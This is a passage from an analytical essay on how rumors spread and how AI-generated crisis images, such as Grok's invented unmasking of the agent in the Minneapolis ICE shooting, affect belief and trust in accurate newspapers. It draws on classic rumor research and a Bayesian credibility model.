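The seemingly contradictory results are mostly compatible. Anxious people may spread more rumors than calm people, and a frightened town may produce more rumors than a calm one, even if nobody prefers the scariest rumor. A researcher who asks only "How anxious were you?" can't tell which of these is happening.

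Most people who see a synthetic image during an emergency are already afraid. If they forward it, their fear of the emergency may be the reason, and a written post might have spread just as well. To show that an image spreads because it is frightening, a researcher would have to measure how much fear it adds.

### Rumors that blame someone

In their 1945 paper, which Schramm reprints, Allport and Postman argue that rumors circulate because they both explain and relieve emotional tension. An American who felt jittery after Pearl Harbor could account for the feeling by believing that the Japanese had wiped out the fleet. Festinger later drew a similar idea from the Indian earthquake. Telling the rumor brings relief because someone who tells a neighbor that the Cape Cod Canal is full of corpses has shared a private fear for a son at the front and feels less alone with it.

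Blaming someone offers both an explanation and relief. Families whose sons had gone to war looked for someone to hold responsible and found an answer in the false story that Jews were evading the draft. Allport and Postman compare hostility to the air in an inner tube. The pressure drops whether people let the air out through the valve, by directing their hostility at Germany and Japan, or through a puncture, by turning on an innocent group.

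The psychologist Robert Knapp analyzed 1,000 rumors from all parts of the United States in 1942. He classed 66 percent as hostile, 25 percent as fearful and 2 percent as wishful, and could not classify the remaining 7 percent. The hostile rumors included claims that the Army was wasting whole sides of beef and that the Russians were greasing their guns with butter from American aid. After a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, a fearful rumor spread that a ship with thousands of nurses aboard had been torpedoed. As victory approached, rumors shifted almost entirely to the end of the fighting.

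Knapp's figures show what the rumors were about, but not whether telling them made anyone feel better. Testing that would require measuring people's tension before and after. In the campus lockdown study, students who came across more conflicting information reported more stress, although hearing rumors is different from telling them. If Allport and Postman are right about the tellers, passing on a rumor might calm the teller but alarm the listener, who would then have a reason to pass it on too.

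The theory allows for people to blame news outlets but does not single outlets out. The target need not be guilty, and a newspaper that tells frightened residents there was no fire gives them someone to be angry with. The usual scapegoats in 1942 included the Administration, whose candor about the war many people distrusted. But the theory explains why people blame somebody, not how they choose whom to blame, and in the examples they often turn on a group they already resent. The story that Jews were evading the draft did not last long, which Allport and Postman attributed to the large number of Jews who had enlisted. When food ran short, people blamed Jews for the black market instead. By this reasoning, a frightened reader would blame a newspaper she already disliked but probably not one she trusted, even if it contradicted her.

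The press is missing from Allport and Postman's list of the most frequent scapegoats. That could be because few people blamed it, or because of how investigators collected the rumors. Knapp's material came from two magazines and a *Boston Herald* column called the Rumor Clinic. The clinic also had volunteer "rumor wardens", who, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Loose Lips*, listened for rumors in places like hair salons and cafes. People who thought newspapers lied had little reason to help one collect rumors.

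In the 2007 article, DiFonzo and Bordia predict more specifically that people often spread negative rumors about whoever they feel is threatening them. In preliminary results from their experiments, participants who imagined that a supervisor had broken an unwritten understanding with them were much more likely to spread a negative rumor about that supervisor. One man who was angry with his boss admitted on a radio program that he had spread a false rumor that the boss had herpes. The rumor lasted at least two years.

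In the harbour case, this suggests that the resident will turn on the newspaper if she feels it betrayed her, for example by hiding a danger to her children. The image of the ship could make her feel this way even though the newspaper had done nothing wrong. But the experiments were about imaginary bosses, and readers have a weaker personal bond with a newspaper than employees have with a supervisor.

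### AI images of the Los Angeles fires

The Southern California wildfires of January 2025 destroyed more than 18,000 buildings and forced over 200,000 people to leave their homes. *Communicating the Crisis or Misinforming the Public* (Elhosary, Issaka and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 posts on X with pictures or videos of the fires that fact-checkers had flagged as AI-generated, along with 100 comments on each post. One image showed the Hollywood sign in flames with an extra L, which many viewers overlooked.

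Elhosary and colleagues report an emotional tone for 75 of these 83 posts. More of them conveyed quieter feelings such as sympathy and hope (44) than fear, panic or anger (31). The researchers judged that 30 of the 83 posts were meant to mislead, for instance by showing fires in places that were not burning.

About 81 percent of the comments treated the picture as misleading or doubted that it was real. The other 19 percent responded to the disaster or the emotion in the picture without raising doubts. Many people were moved, then felt deceived when they learned from a reply or a community note (a correction written by X users) that the picture was AI-generated. They were angry mainly at the people who had made the pictures and the platforms that had not labeled them. Some also worried about the integrity of the media and how anyone could trust information in a crisis.

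The 81 percent figure is a poor estimate of how many viewers recognized the fakes. Fact-checkers had flagged every picture in the sample, one skeptical comment can prompt others, and people who believed a picture may have felt no need to comment. The anger at the creators came from people who had learned that the picture was fake. Someone who still thinks it is real has no reason to blame its creator and might blame a newspaper that contradicts it.

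The categories also make it hard to separate fear from suspicion. Elhosary and colleagues counted 39 percent of the comments as negative, a category that includes both fear and skepticism. They counted 2,905 as positive, which they define as conveying optimism or trust. Only 5,395 comments were negative or neutral, but 6,729 called the picture misinformation or doubted it, so at least 1,334 comments must have been both positive and doubting. A person can praise a touching picture and also say that it is fake, so the "positive" label is little help in judging whether the picture frightened anyone or whether anyone believed it.

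The number of reposts ranged from 10 to 22,000. Elhosary and colleagues did not test whether frightening pictures spread further than sad ones, and had no authentic photographs of the fires for comparison. Fact-checkers tend to examine what has already attracted attention, so the sample also leaves out most pictures that nobody shared. The researchers call for work on how people respond to AI-generated and authentic crisis images, and on whether labels change how willing people are to share them.

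A useful experiment would show people versions of the same emergency picture that vary separately in how frightening and how believable they are. It would measure people's anxiety before and after they see the picture and record whether they share it. If Pezzo and Beckstead's pattern holds for pictures, people who believe the picture should share the frightening version most, and people who don't should share it no more than the mild one. Participants could then read an accurate newspaper report that contradicts the picture and say whom they blame. Comparing their answers with how much they trusted the newspaper beforehand would show whether fear turns people against an outlet they trusted or only gives them another reason to dislike one they already distrusted.

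## How a synthetic picture becomes evidence in a rumor

In Pezzo and Beckstead's studies, people mostly passed on a frightening rumor if they believed it. A picture can make them believe it. Allport and Postman's experiments, the best-known work on how rumors change, also used pictures, but the people who passed the story along never saw them and relied on each other's words. Someone who receives an AI-generated image can see it herself, so different errors arise at different points.

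### A picture in other people's words

In the 1945 paper that Schramm reprints, Allport and Postman projected a slide, usually a dramatic scene full of detail, while six or seven volunteers waited in the next room. One volunteer came in, stood where they couldn't see the screen, and listened as someone described about twenty details. Each volunteer then repeated the account to the next, and the audience could compare every version with the slide. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers, hospital patients, police officials and schoolchildren.

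Across 11 experiments, Allport and Postman found that a story lost about 70 percent of its details within five or six retellings, a process called leveling. Most of the loss came early, and once the story had shrunk to a short statement, people repeated it almost by rote.

As leveling removes details from a story, the few that survive become more prominent, which is called sharpening. In one series, a volunteer heard that a man was "remonstrating" with a boy who was stealing, and the unusual word lasted to the end of the chain. Tellers also exaggerated what they kept. They turned one figure in a picture into four, and described a subway train standing at a platform as moving.

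Assimilation changes details to fit what the tellers expect. One slide showed a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives, but people usually said it carried medical supplies. Tellers also moved a drugstore from the middle of a block to the corner. Another slide showed a white man holding a razor while he argued with a Black man, and in more than half of the experiments with that slide, the final version put the razor in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman warned that this did not prove hatred, since people can repeat a stereotype without thinking about it.

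Tellers also filled gaps, and Allport and Postman called this closure, a term from Gestalt psychology. "Loew's Pa..." on a theater sign became "Loew's Palace". One volunteer, given a badly garbled account of the subway scene, decided there must have been an accident. The next listeners found this plausible and made more of it.

### Rumors that stayed accurate

Allport and Postman admitted that their laboratory experiments differed from real life in five ways. They argued that four of these made the laboratory reports more accurate than real rumors. The volunteers spoke before an audience, which made them cautious, and they gave about twice as many details without one. They were also told to be accurate, retold the story almost immediately after hearing it, and had no personal stake in it. The fifth difference, that volunteers could not ask questions, was the only one they thought made the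 reports less accurate. Allport and Postman concluded that a rumor is never a valid guide to belief or conduct.

That claim is too strong, probably in part because the volunteers weren't allowed to ask questions. Caplow's soldiers could question what they heard, and their reports often became more accurate. In Schachter and Burdick's school experiment, the planted rumor spread with little distortion. The girls could talk to each other freely, and they cared about the removal of their classmates.

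The planted rumor was also short. A single claim about four classmates and some missing examinations is easier to remember than twenty details of a crowded street. Allport and Postman found that people reproduce a short statement faithfully, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Many rumors in an emergency are short from the start, such as "A ship is burning at the quay," and have little detail to lose in the retelling.

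### When the picture itself travels

People can forward the picture without having to remember it. Each viewer also sees the smoke and the cranes for herself, whereas a listener in Allport and Postman's chain knew the story was secondhand.

Much of the distortion now happens when someone makes the picture. A user might type "cargo ship on fire at night in a harbour". From those nine words, the model produces a scene with hundreds of details, the reverse of leveling. It fills in what the user left out with whatever usually appears with burning ships in its training images, much as the volunteers moved the drugstore to the corner. A viewer can easily mistake each added detail for something a camera recorded.

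People also change pictures as they pass them on. In January 2026, after a federal agent shot Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, an AI-generated picture of her circulated. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) compares two versions. In the wide one, the woman sits in the passenger seat and nobody is at the wheel. The version that spread on Bluesky was cropped and mirrored, so she seemed to be driving. If someone did this on purpose, they leveled the picture by cropping out a detail that did not fit the story, and assimilated it by flipping the rest to fit better.

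### What makes a synthetic picture convincing

Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, tested which properties of a picture are associated with belief in a false headline. They showed 212 American adults 20 AI-generated pictures with false headlines and 20 real photographs with true ones. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how realistic and how surprising each picture was and how much evidence it gave for its headline. Then they rated how much they believed the headline.

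Participants' ratings of realism and evidence predicted their belief in the false headlines, but their ratings of surprise did not. Each extra point of realism went with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29. So the model predicts about 3.3 points more belief in a headline if a participant rates its picture five points higher on both scales.

These are participants' own ratings, so people who already found a headline plausible might have rated its picture as better evidence. The realism ratings are less open to this problem because participants gave them before seeing the headline. The experiment also had no headlines without pictures, so it cannot show how much belief a picture adds. It does suggest that an effective fake must both look real and bear on the claim, so a realistic image of an undamaged ship would do little for a rumor about a fire.

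This experiment gives only a rough idea of how well people recognise synthetic images, because nobody had to sort the pictures into real and fake. On average, participants rated their belief in the false headlines 4.14 and in the true ones 4.81 on a ten-point scale, a gap of 0.67. Guo and colleagues gave the same headlines to another 150 people who had not rated the pictures first, and the gap was 0.37. People who had looked closely at the pictures believed the false headlines slightly less and the true ones just as much, so they were a little better at telling true from false without being more skeptical in general. But the true headlines included accidents and strange phenomena that sound false, which would narrow the gap however people judged the pictures. The synthetic pictures came from a forum for Midjourney users, and newer image generators make fewer visible mistakes.

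Social media comments give another rough measure of whether people notice that a picture is AI-generated. In *The illusion of reality*, Miskolczi collected comments under AI-generated pictures on 12 public Facebook pages in the spring of 2025. After he removed suspected bots and meaningless comments, 8,922 remained. The most common response was a birthday greeting to a nonexistent person. Only 269 comments, or 3 percent, pointed out that the picture was AI-generated or fake. Another 167 mocked the other commenters or joked in a way that suggested they knew.

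The pictures should have been fairly easy to recognize as AI-generated. Miskolczi included an image only if he found at least two kinds of visible flaw, such as extra fingers or unreadable lettering, and an online detector put the chance of AI at 60 percent or more. With a threshold that low, a few may have been real photographs. But the pictures showed old couples, farm weddings and the face of Jesus in a landscape. Someone who comments "Amen" may not care whether the picture is real, and someone who notices an extra finger may not comment at all.

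About 81 percent of the comments under the AI images of the Los Angeles fires expressed doubt, but many of those commenters had probably already read that the pictures were fake. People also have more reason to question a picture of a burning landmark than one of a birthday cake. In the first hour of a breaking event, viewers have that reason to doubt, but no one has yet published a check to help them.

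### Evidence and frames

People have to interpret a picture to decide what it is evidence of. Starbird describes rumoring as a process in which people fit evidence to frames. *Misinformation is more than just bad facts*, her article reposted by Brewminate, defines evidence as the things people see, read and hear in the world, and frames as the mental structures they use to interpret it. A frame directs people's attention to some evidence, and new evidence can strengthen a frame or make people drop it.

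*frames for collective sensemaking* quotes Starbird's example of "Sharpiegate", a rumor from the 2020 US presidential election about the felt-tip pens that voters used on their ballots. Before the election, President Trump and other prominent people had told supporters to expect fraud. Some of those supporters then misread their own experience of voting as a sign of fraud, posted about it online, and found others with similar stories. The pens and the marks they left were real, but the supporters' interpretation was wrong. Starbird writes in *A Spotlight on Rumors* that faulty frames, as well as bad facts, mislead people.

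In *What is going on?*, Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron studied 479 tweets about the 2022 midterm election in Arizona, sampled from 1.8 million. They argue that misleading rumors arise mostly from the way people interpret evidence, often accurate, through a politically charged frame. This was easy to observe on Twitter, where users could quote someone else's post and add a new interpretation above it.

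If they are right, removing every synthetic image would still leave many false rumors. But image generators let a person with a frame make evidence that fits it, whereas the voters in 2020 had to find something in their own experience that fitted the fraud story.

### The masked agent in Minneapolis

Just after 9:30 a.m. on Wednesday, January 7, 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Nicole Good, 37, in a residential part of Minneapolis. Bystanders' videos spread within hours. People argued over why the agent had fired, but viewers could not identify him because he wore a mask. Federal officials would not name him. A spokeswoman for the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, told Tuquero (*Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, 2026) that the department would not "expose" him.

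Some X users uploaded frames from a video of the ICE agent involved in the Renee Nicole Good shooting and asked xAI's chatbot Grok to remove his mask. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, traced the resulting pictures to Grok and found no recording of the agent without his mask, before or after the shooting. The pictures showed a man without a mask in the agent's gear, smiling in some versions. One post drew more than a million views, according to Gizmodo, and a Facebook user asked readers to help identify the man and call the police.

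By late Wednesday, users had attached the name Steve Grove to the invented face. Thompson (2026), in *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent*, found a Facebook post from that day with the name, an AI-altered picture and a demand that the county prosecute him. Nobody has established where the name came from. Hillis (2026), in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals*, reports that the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta thought users had probably run the face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong man. Tuquero notes that Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, resembles the man in the pictures, which fits that explanation.

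An example with invented numbers shows why such a search goes wrong. Suppose a search tool covers photographs of 200 million people and wrongly matches one stranger in a million. It will return about 200 strangers for any face. If the face is real, the right person may also be in the results. If a chatbot made up the nose, mouth and chin, he probably isn't, and the user picks one of the strangers.

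Steven Grove had never been to Minnesota. He woke on Thursday to a Facebook page full of accusations, and he and his family later faced threats. Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. He told a local newspaper, "I never go by 'Steve,'" as NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports, and added that he had 20 inches of hair, unlike the man in the pictures.

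Another Steve Grove is the publisher and chief executive of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, the main newspaper in Minneapolis. One post about him began, "Let's find his address and whole history", and thousands more followed. According to Hillis, people soon accused the newspaper of covering up the truth, and continued to after credible outlets had named the real agent. The newspaper stated that the agent had no known affiliation with it and blamed what it believed was a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". That is possible, but many angry people asking the same chatbot the same question could also look like a coordinated campaign. Calls for a boycott continued, and an X account with more than 155,000 followers claimed that Grove and the newspaper shared responsibility for the shooting.

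Meanwhile, on Thursday, Sawyer, Mannix and Nelson named the agent as Jonathan Ross in the *Star Tribune* article *Star Tribune identifies ICE agent who fatally shot woman in Minneapolis*. They relied on a person with knowledge of the case and checked the name against court documents about a driver who had dragged Ross with a car the year before. The Intercept (2026) credits the newspaper as the first to identify him publicly.

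### Closure by machine

Allport and Postman's idea of closure fits the Minneapolis case closely, because the videos lacked the information people most wanted. In the 1940s, the volunteer who could not make sense of the subway scene said there must have been an accident, and his wording showed that he was guessing. Grok gave its users what looked like a photograph, in which an invented chin looked just like a recorded one.

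Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, who analyzes digital images, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to make up facial details. The result can be sharp and still be useless for identifying anyone. The face was smiling in one of Grok's pictures and straight-faced in another, a sign that Grok had made up details rather than recovered the hidden face.

People then put a name to the face themselves. The name belonged to a newspaper publisher in the same city, which could explain, to anyone who already suspected a cover-up, why the press had not identified the agent. In Allport and Postman's terms, people assimilated a coincidence to the main theme of the story. The AI edit started this process, but the suspicion of the newspaper came from what people added to it.

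In September 2025, after the political activist Charlie Kirk was shot, the FBI released security camera pictures of a suspect in sunglasses, and people used AI tools to sharpen the pictures. According to Gizmodo, some people were confused when the police photograph of the man later arrested looked nothing like the sharpened versions. That month people also used AI to "enhance" a grainy photograph of President Trump, and the tool added a large lump to his head.

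Crowds also accused the wrong people before generative AI. After the Boston Marathon bombings of April 2013, Twitter users tried to identify the bombers and named innocent people. In *Could This Be True?*, Starbird, Spiro and colleagues coded the tweets in three rumors about the bombings. The accusation rumor accounted for 27,934 tweets, four times as many as the other two together. Of these, 82 percent affirmed the accusation, 16 percent denied it, and only 12 percent expressed any uncertainty. But users could at least compare a name with the photographs the FBI had released of the actual suspects, whereas in Minneapolis they had no picture of a face until Grok generated one.

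A fake picture of a suspect doesn't have to come from AI, either. After a mass shooting in Minneapolis on September 2, 2026, users circulated a picture of a supposed transgender shooter called Samantha Hyde. State investigators had identified the suspect as Carlton Neal Johnson II, a 35-year-old man. Lead Stories' *Suspect In Minneapolis Mass Shooting Was NOT Trans Shooter Samantha Hyde* (2026) found several signs of digital editing and judged the picture a parody of an old internet joke that blames shootings on a man called Sam Hyde.

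### Why this rumor caught on

Spiro and Starbird's rumor threat framework works as a checklist. They developed it around elections but think it has much wider uses. Some entries describe the situation, such as uncertainty and low trust in official information. Others describe the rumor, such as its significance, novelty, emotional charge and evidence. The rest describe the network it moves through, including how easily people can take part. The table compares Spiro and Starbird's own reading of the 1954 Seattle windshield rumor, which ended quickly, with an application of the checklist to Minneapolis.

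| Dimension | Seattle, 1954 | Minneapolis, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Unknown cause of the pits, unknown risk from fallout | Masked agent, no official name |
| Trust in official information | High, if reports from the time are right | Low among those who thought the government was shielding him |
| Significance | Possible danger from nuclear tests | A killing by a federal agent |
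| Novelty | Mass car ownership and hydrogen bombs | A face nobody had seen |
| Emotion | Fear, and annoyance at the damage | Anger and grief |
| Compelling evidence | Pits in one's own windshield | A realistic face on the agent's real uniform |
| Chance to take part | Inspecting the car | Asking Grok for a picture, searching for a match |

Taking part in a rumor can make its evidence more convincing. A driver who found a pit in her own windshield probably trusted that discovery more than a stranger's. A user who typed "remove the mask" and received a face could feel the same way, even though he had asked for the result. Starbird and colleagues use the sociological term "milling" for the way people in a crisis propose theories, ask leading questions and challenge each other. With an image generator, people can also mill by asking it a question and posting the answer as a photograph.

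The checklist's close fit to this case is weak evidence that it works, because anyone who scores a rumor after it has become famous will find high scores. A fair test would score many rumors in their first hour, including those that never spread widely, and check whether the scores predicted which ones did.

### Harassment and suspicion, but no measure of trust

In this case, people harassed a publisher and accused an accurate newspaper of a cover-up after an AI-altered picture spread. This does not show that the public trusted the newspaper less afterward, because the posts came from people who chose to write them and do not indicate what the much larger number of silent readers thought.

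The *Star Tribune* also faced criticism that did not rely on the fake face. The Department of Homeland Security told Gizmodo that the newspaper's staff "should be absolutely ashamed of themselves for their reckless behavior" and should delete the story that named Ross. So the government attacked the newspaper for identifying the agent, while other people attacked it for hiding who the agent was. Even if a survey had found less trust in the newspaper that week, researchers could not have attributed the drop to the picture without asking people which complaint they shared.

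The available figures point the other way, though they measure attention rather than trust. Media Confidential's *Top 30 U-S News Websites During January* (2026) reports 16.3 million visits to the *Star Tribune*'s site that month, 126 percent more than in December and the largest monthly rise among the 30 biggest US news sites. Federal agents shot and killed two Minnesota residents in January, and people will read a newspaper they dislike when it has the local news. At the end of the month, Grove (2026) wrote in *A rallying cry for local news* that he had received more emails and phone calls than at any time since he joined the newspaper, and he mentioned donations from readers.

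It is also unknown what the accusers thought of the newspaper on January 6. Some may have been loyal readers who turned against it because of a convincing face and an unlucky name. Others may have canceled their subscriptions years earlier.

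## When a false picture contradicts an accurate report

No survey recorded what the quieter readers of the *Star Tribune* thought of the picture and the denials. But we can work out what a sensible reader should conclude when a convincing picture contradicts an accurate report, and then ask whether people behave that way. With plausible numbers, she ends up believing the report but trusting the newspaper a little less than before.

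### Judging the claim and the newspaper together

A surprising claim can change a listener's mind about the claim, the person making it, or both. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, give the example of a speaker who says the Earth is flat. The listener mostly responds by lowering her opinion of the speaker.

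The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann put this idea into a model in 2003. They assume that a reliable source always reports the truth and that an unreliable one might as well be tossing a coin. The version used here is more lenient and lets a reliable newspaper be wrong one time in twenty. Three quantities describe what the harbour resident thinks, and all the values are invented:

- h is the probability she gives to the rumor that a ship is on fire. It starts at 0.2.
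- t is the newspaper's credibility, the probability she gives to the newspaper being reliable. It starts at 0.8.
- q is the probability that an unreliable newspaper would deny the fire, whether or not there is one. If it guesses, q is 0.5.

Now the newspaper denies that any ship is burning. A reliable newspaper denies a real fire by mistake 5 percent of the time and correctly denies an imaginary one 95 percent of the time. The resident should therefore expect a denial from a reliable newspaper with probability

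0.05h + 0.95(1 − h) = 0.95 − 0.9h

which is 0.77 when h is 0.2. An unreliable newspaper would issue the denial with probability 0.5, so the denial is a point in the newspaper's favor. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this into a new credibility and a new belief in the fire:

new t = t(0.95 − 0.9h) ÷ [t(0.95 − 0.9h) + (1 − t)q]

new h = h[0.05t + q(1 − t)] ÷ [t(0.95 − 0.9h) + (1 − t)q]

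The expression in square brackets after each division sign is the total probability of a denial, here 0.716. Because the rumor is unlikely, denying it raises the newspaper's credibility slightly, from 0.80 to 0.616 ÷ 0.716, or 0.86, and belief in the fire drops to 0.04.

### What the picture changes

Suppose she sees the AI-generated image of the burning ship first, and thinks such a picture is nine times more likely to appear if a ship is on fire than if none is. Her odds of a fire were 1 to 4, so they become 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69. She has no reason yet to change her opinion of the newspaper, which has published nothing.

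The denial surprises her because she expected a reliable newspaper to deny the fire with a probability of only 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a newspaper that guesses. The newspaper's credibility falls from 0.80 to 0.72. Her belief in the fire falls much further, from 0.69 to 0.27.

The correction persuades her, but she still trusts the newspaper less. If a researcher asked her only whether a ship had burned, she would say probably not, and the researcher would miss her loss of trust.

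A denial lowers credibility whenever a reliable newspaper would be less likely to issue it than an unreliable one. With q at 0.5, that means

0.95 − 0.9h < 0.5, or h > 0.5

The newspaper's denial lowers a reader's trust in it if she already thought the rumor more likely true than false. Collins and colleagues give the same threshold for Bovens and Hartmann's original model, where any message that the listener thought less than 50 percent likely lowers its source's credibility. The threshold is the same however much the reader trusts the newspaper, but the size of the loss varies. After the picture and the denial, a reader whose trust started at 0.95 ends at 0.93 and gives the fire a probability of 0.15. One whose trust started at 0.5 ends at 0.40 and gives the fire a probability of 0.46.

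A picture has to be stronger evidence to push an unlikely rumor past a probability of one half. If a reader starts at 0.2, the picture has to be more than four times as likely if the rumor is true as if it is false. If the reader starts at 0.05, it has to be more than nineteen times as likely. A fake therefore does the most damage to an accurate newspaper when it shows something that people already somewhat expected.

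By the same calculation, the newspaper's credibility would have risen to 0.84 if its editors had also believed the image and wrongly confirmed the fire.

Suppose the resident later walks down to the quay and sees that no ship has burned. The credibility of the newspaper that denied the fire rises to 0.88, the same as if she had never seen the picture. The newspaper that confirmed the fire drops to 0.29. On these assumptions, a fake does lasting harm to an accurate outlet's credibility only among people who never learn the truth or don't fully believe it when they do.

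The order of events should not matter to a perfect reasoner. If she reads the denial an hour before she sees the picture, she should still end with a belief of 0.27 and a credibility of 0.72. To get there, she has to go back to an article she has already accepted and lower her trust in the newspaper that published it. Someone who doesn't do this will leave the newspaper's credibility at 0.86. A newspaper that reports before the fake appears may keep some trust because few people reconsider an article they have already accepted.

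### A newspaper that would deny it anyway

So far we have assumed that an unreliable newspaper guesses. A suspicious resident might instead imagine, for example, a newspaper that protects the port company and would deny a fire whether or not there was one. For that newspaper, q is 1. The table compares the two assumptions.

| What she has seen | Belief in the fire (q = 0.5) | Credibility (q = 0.5) | Belief in the fire (q = 1) | Credibility (q = 1) |
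|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Denial only | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Picture only | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Picture, then denial | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Picture, denial, then the truth | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.79 |

The newspaper's starting credibility is 0.80 in both cases, and only her idea of how a bad newspaper behaves has changed. The loss of credibility after the picture and the denial is now three times as large, and learning the truth no longer fully restores it. The newspaper gains no credibility from being right about the fire, because a newspaper that always denies would have been right too. After ten denials of false rumors, all proved correct, its credibility would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.71.

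Shibutani's *Rumor* uses the term "neutralization of sources" for persuading people that the enemy runs a propaganda machine. He offers no experiment to show that this works, but the model offers a possible explanation of why it might. People who hear that a source is a propaganda machine expect it to say whatever suits its owners, so its statements then give them little information. Someone who wants people to keep believing a fake picture can do the same to a newspaper by telling them in advance that the press will call it fake.

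Expecting a denial is sometimes reasonable, because governments at war play down their losses. The US Navy was doing so when students in the Pearl Harbor survey doubted its figures.

An outlet that readers suspect of always issuing denials can clear itself by confirming something. If the newspaper reports a real fire that the port company would have liked to hide, readers know it doesn't always deny, and in the model its credibility rises to 1. Real readers' trust would not rise that far, but it would probably rise. This makes the Minneapolis case harder to explain as sensible reasoning. The *Star Tribune* named Jonathan Ross, which a newspaper shielding the agent would not have done, yet the accusations continued. Perhaps the accusers never saw the article, or perhaps they were not weighing evidence about the newspaper at all.

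A reader can go further and treat a denial as a reason to believe the rumor. Collins and colleagues call a source like this anti-reliable. Their example is a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another, leading the buyer to conclude that the other is better. Bovens and Hartmann's model does not allow for such sources, but a model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere does. Suppose a reader gives the newspaper a 0.3 chance of being right 95 percent of the time and a 0.7 chance of being wrong 95 percent of the time. The denial then raises her belief in the fire from 0.69 to 0.83. This happens only if she thinks the newspaper is more likely to mislead than to inform, which is far from the view of a reader who trusted it at 0.8.

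### Do people reason like this?

Collins and colleagues tested whether people judge a source by the claims it makes. In one experiment, 99 people, recruited largely through university mailing lists in Sweden, rated how convincing they found claims on six topics, such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium." They rated each claim again after learning who had made it. Some were told the speaker was Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was Michael, a drug addict. Other participants saw claims that most people would expect, such as advice to drink plenty of fluids. In a companion experiment, 131 people rated the source instead of the claim.

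Across the series, people thought less of a source that made an unexpected claim and more of one that made an expected claim. They also gave more weight to claims from sources they thought reliable. Because participants might have judged the source only when researchers asked them to, a final experiment never mentioned reliability and tested whether one claim from a speaker changed how people took the next. Collins and colleagues conclude that people revise their view of a source spontaneously.

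This supports the direction of the model, but not its numbers. The participants also had good reason to be surprised, since valium is a bad treatment for a cough, whereas the harbour resident is surprised because a fake misled her. She can't tell that her surprise comes from a fake, so it seems likely that she would trust the newspaper less, just as the participants trusted the nurse less. But the experiments involved strangers in short texts. People have years of experience with a local newspaper, so one odd claim may count for less against it.

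That experience could be the better guide. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used computer simulations to compare two ways of judging a source. In outcome-based updating, a person checks past reports against what turned out to be true. In expectation-based updating, she checks a report against what she currently believes, as the resident does when she marks the newspaper down. Agents who adjusted their trust by expectation after each of ten reports ended up about as accurate as agents whose trust never changed. So a reader who trusts the newspaper less because it contradicts a picture follows a reasonable rule that does little for her accuracy. She would learn more by checking how well the newspaper's reports on the last few emergencies had held up.

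In an experiment by Nekmat and Kong (2019), summarized by the Institute for Public Relations, 366 people read the same news article about an organization's food-poisoning crisis. They then saw a rumor that made factual claims, a rumor that offered only opinion, or no rumor. Participants found the rumor that made factual claims more believable, and those who believed a rumor blamed the organization more and liked it less. The type of rumor affected blame only by affecting whether people believed it.

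An AI image is in effect a specific factual claim, so by this finding it should do more harm than an angry post without evidence. The result is hard to apply to newspapers for two reasons. First, the researchers assigned the rumors at random but could not assign belief, and people who already disliked the organization may have believed the rumors more easily. Second, the rumors accused the organization itself, whereas the image of the ship contains no accusation against the newspaper, so the resident has to infer that the newspaper made a mistake or lied.

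Neither set of experiments showed people a convincing fake and then an accurate report that contradicted it. The model's central prediction is that trust in the outlet falls among readers who thought the rumor was more likely true than not, and rises among the rest. Researchers could test this with AI-generated images. They would need to ask people how likely they thought the event was before they read the report, and how much they trusted the outlet before and after.

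### Discomfort

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance offers a different explanation. A resident who believes the picture and trusts the newspaper is uncomfortable when the two conflict, and can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the newspaper is covering something up. According to Shibutani's summary of the theory, people also avoid situations and information likely to make the discomfort worse.

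In the Bayesian model, it makes no difference whether she kept the picture to herself or sent it to thirty neighbours with a warning to get out. Under dissonance theory, she has a reason to keep believing the picture if she sent it, because admitting that the ship never burned means admitting that she frightened thirty people for nothing. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of their participants to forward a fake before showing everyone the correction. If the forwarders then thought worse of the newspaper than the others did, the Bayesian model would be missing something important.

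The model and Festinger's theory also differ on recovery. In the model, the newspaper's credibility recovers to 0.88 when the reader learns the truth. But if Festinger is right that people avoid uncomfortable information, the readers who most need to learn the truth are the least likely to look for it, and the newspaper's loss of credibility with them could be permanent.

Dissonance theory, however, predicts that she will do something about the discomfort but not which belief she will give up. She could just as easily conclude that the picture was fake and feel foolish for a minute. To predict which outcome will occur, the theory needs a further rule, for instance that people give up whichever belief is easier to abandon, and someone then has to measure how hard each one is to abandon. The Bayesian model gives exact answers, but from inputs that nobody has measured. Both accounts can also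 be true of the same person, who may lower her trust for good reasons and later refuse to raise it for bad ones.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

The example depends on the resident thinking the picture is nine times as likely if the ship is burning as if it isn't. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) gives a reason why people give recordings so much weight. She argues that audio and video recordings serve as an "epistemic backstop", meaning that they catch errors in what people tell each other and keep them honest.

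According to Rini, recordings do this in two ways. One is acute correction, when a recording shows that someone's account was false. President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial to the public. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. His closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

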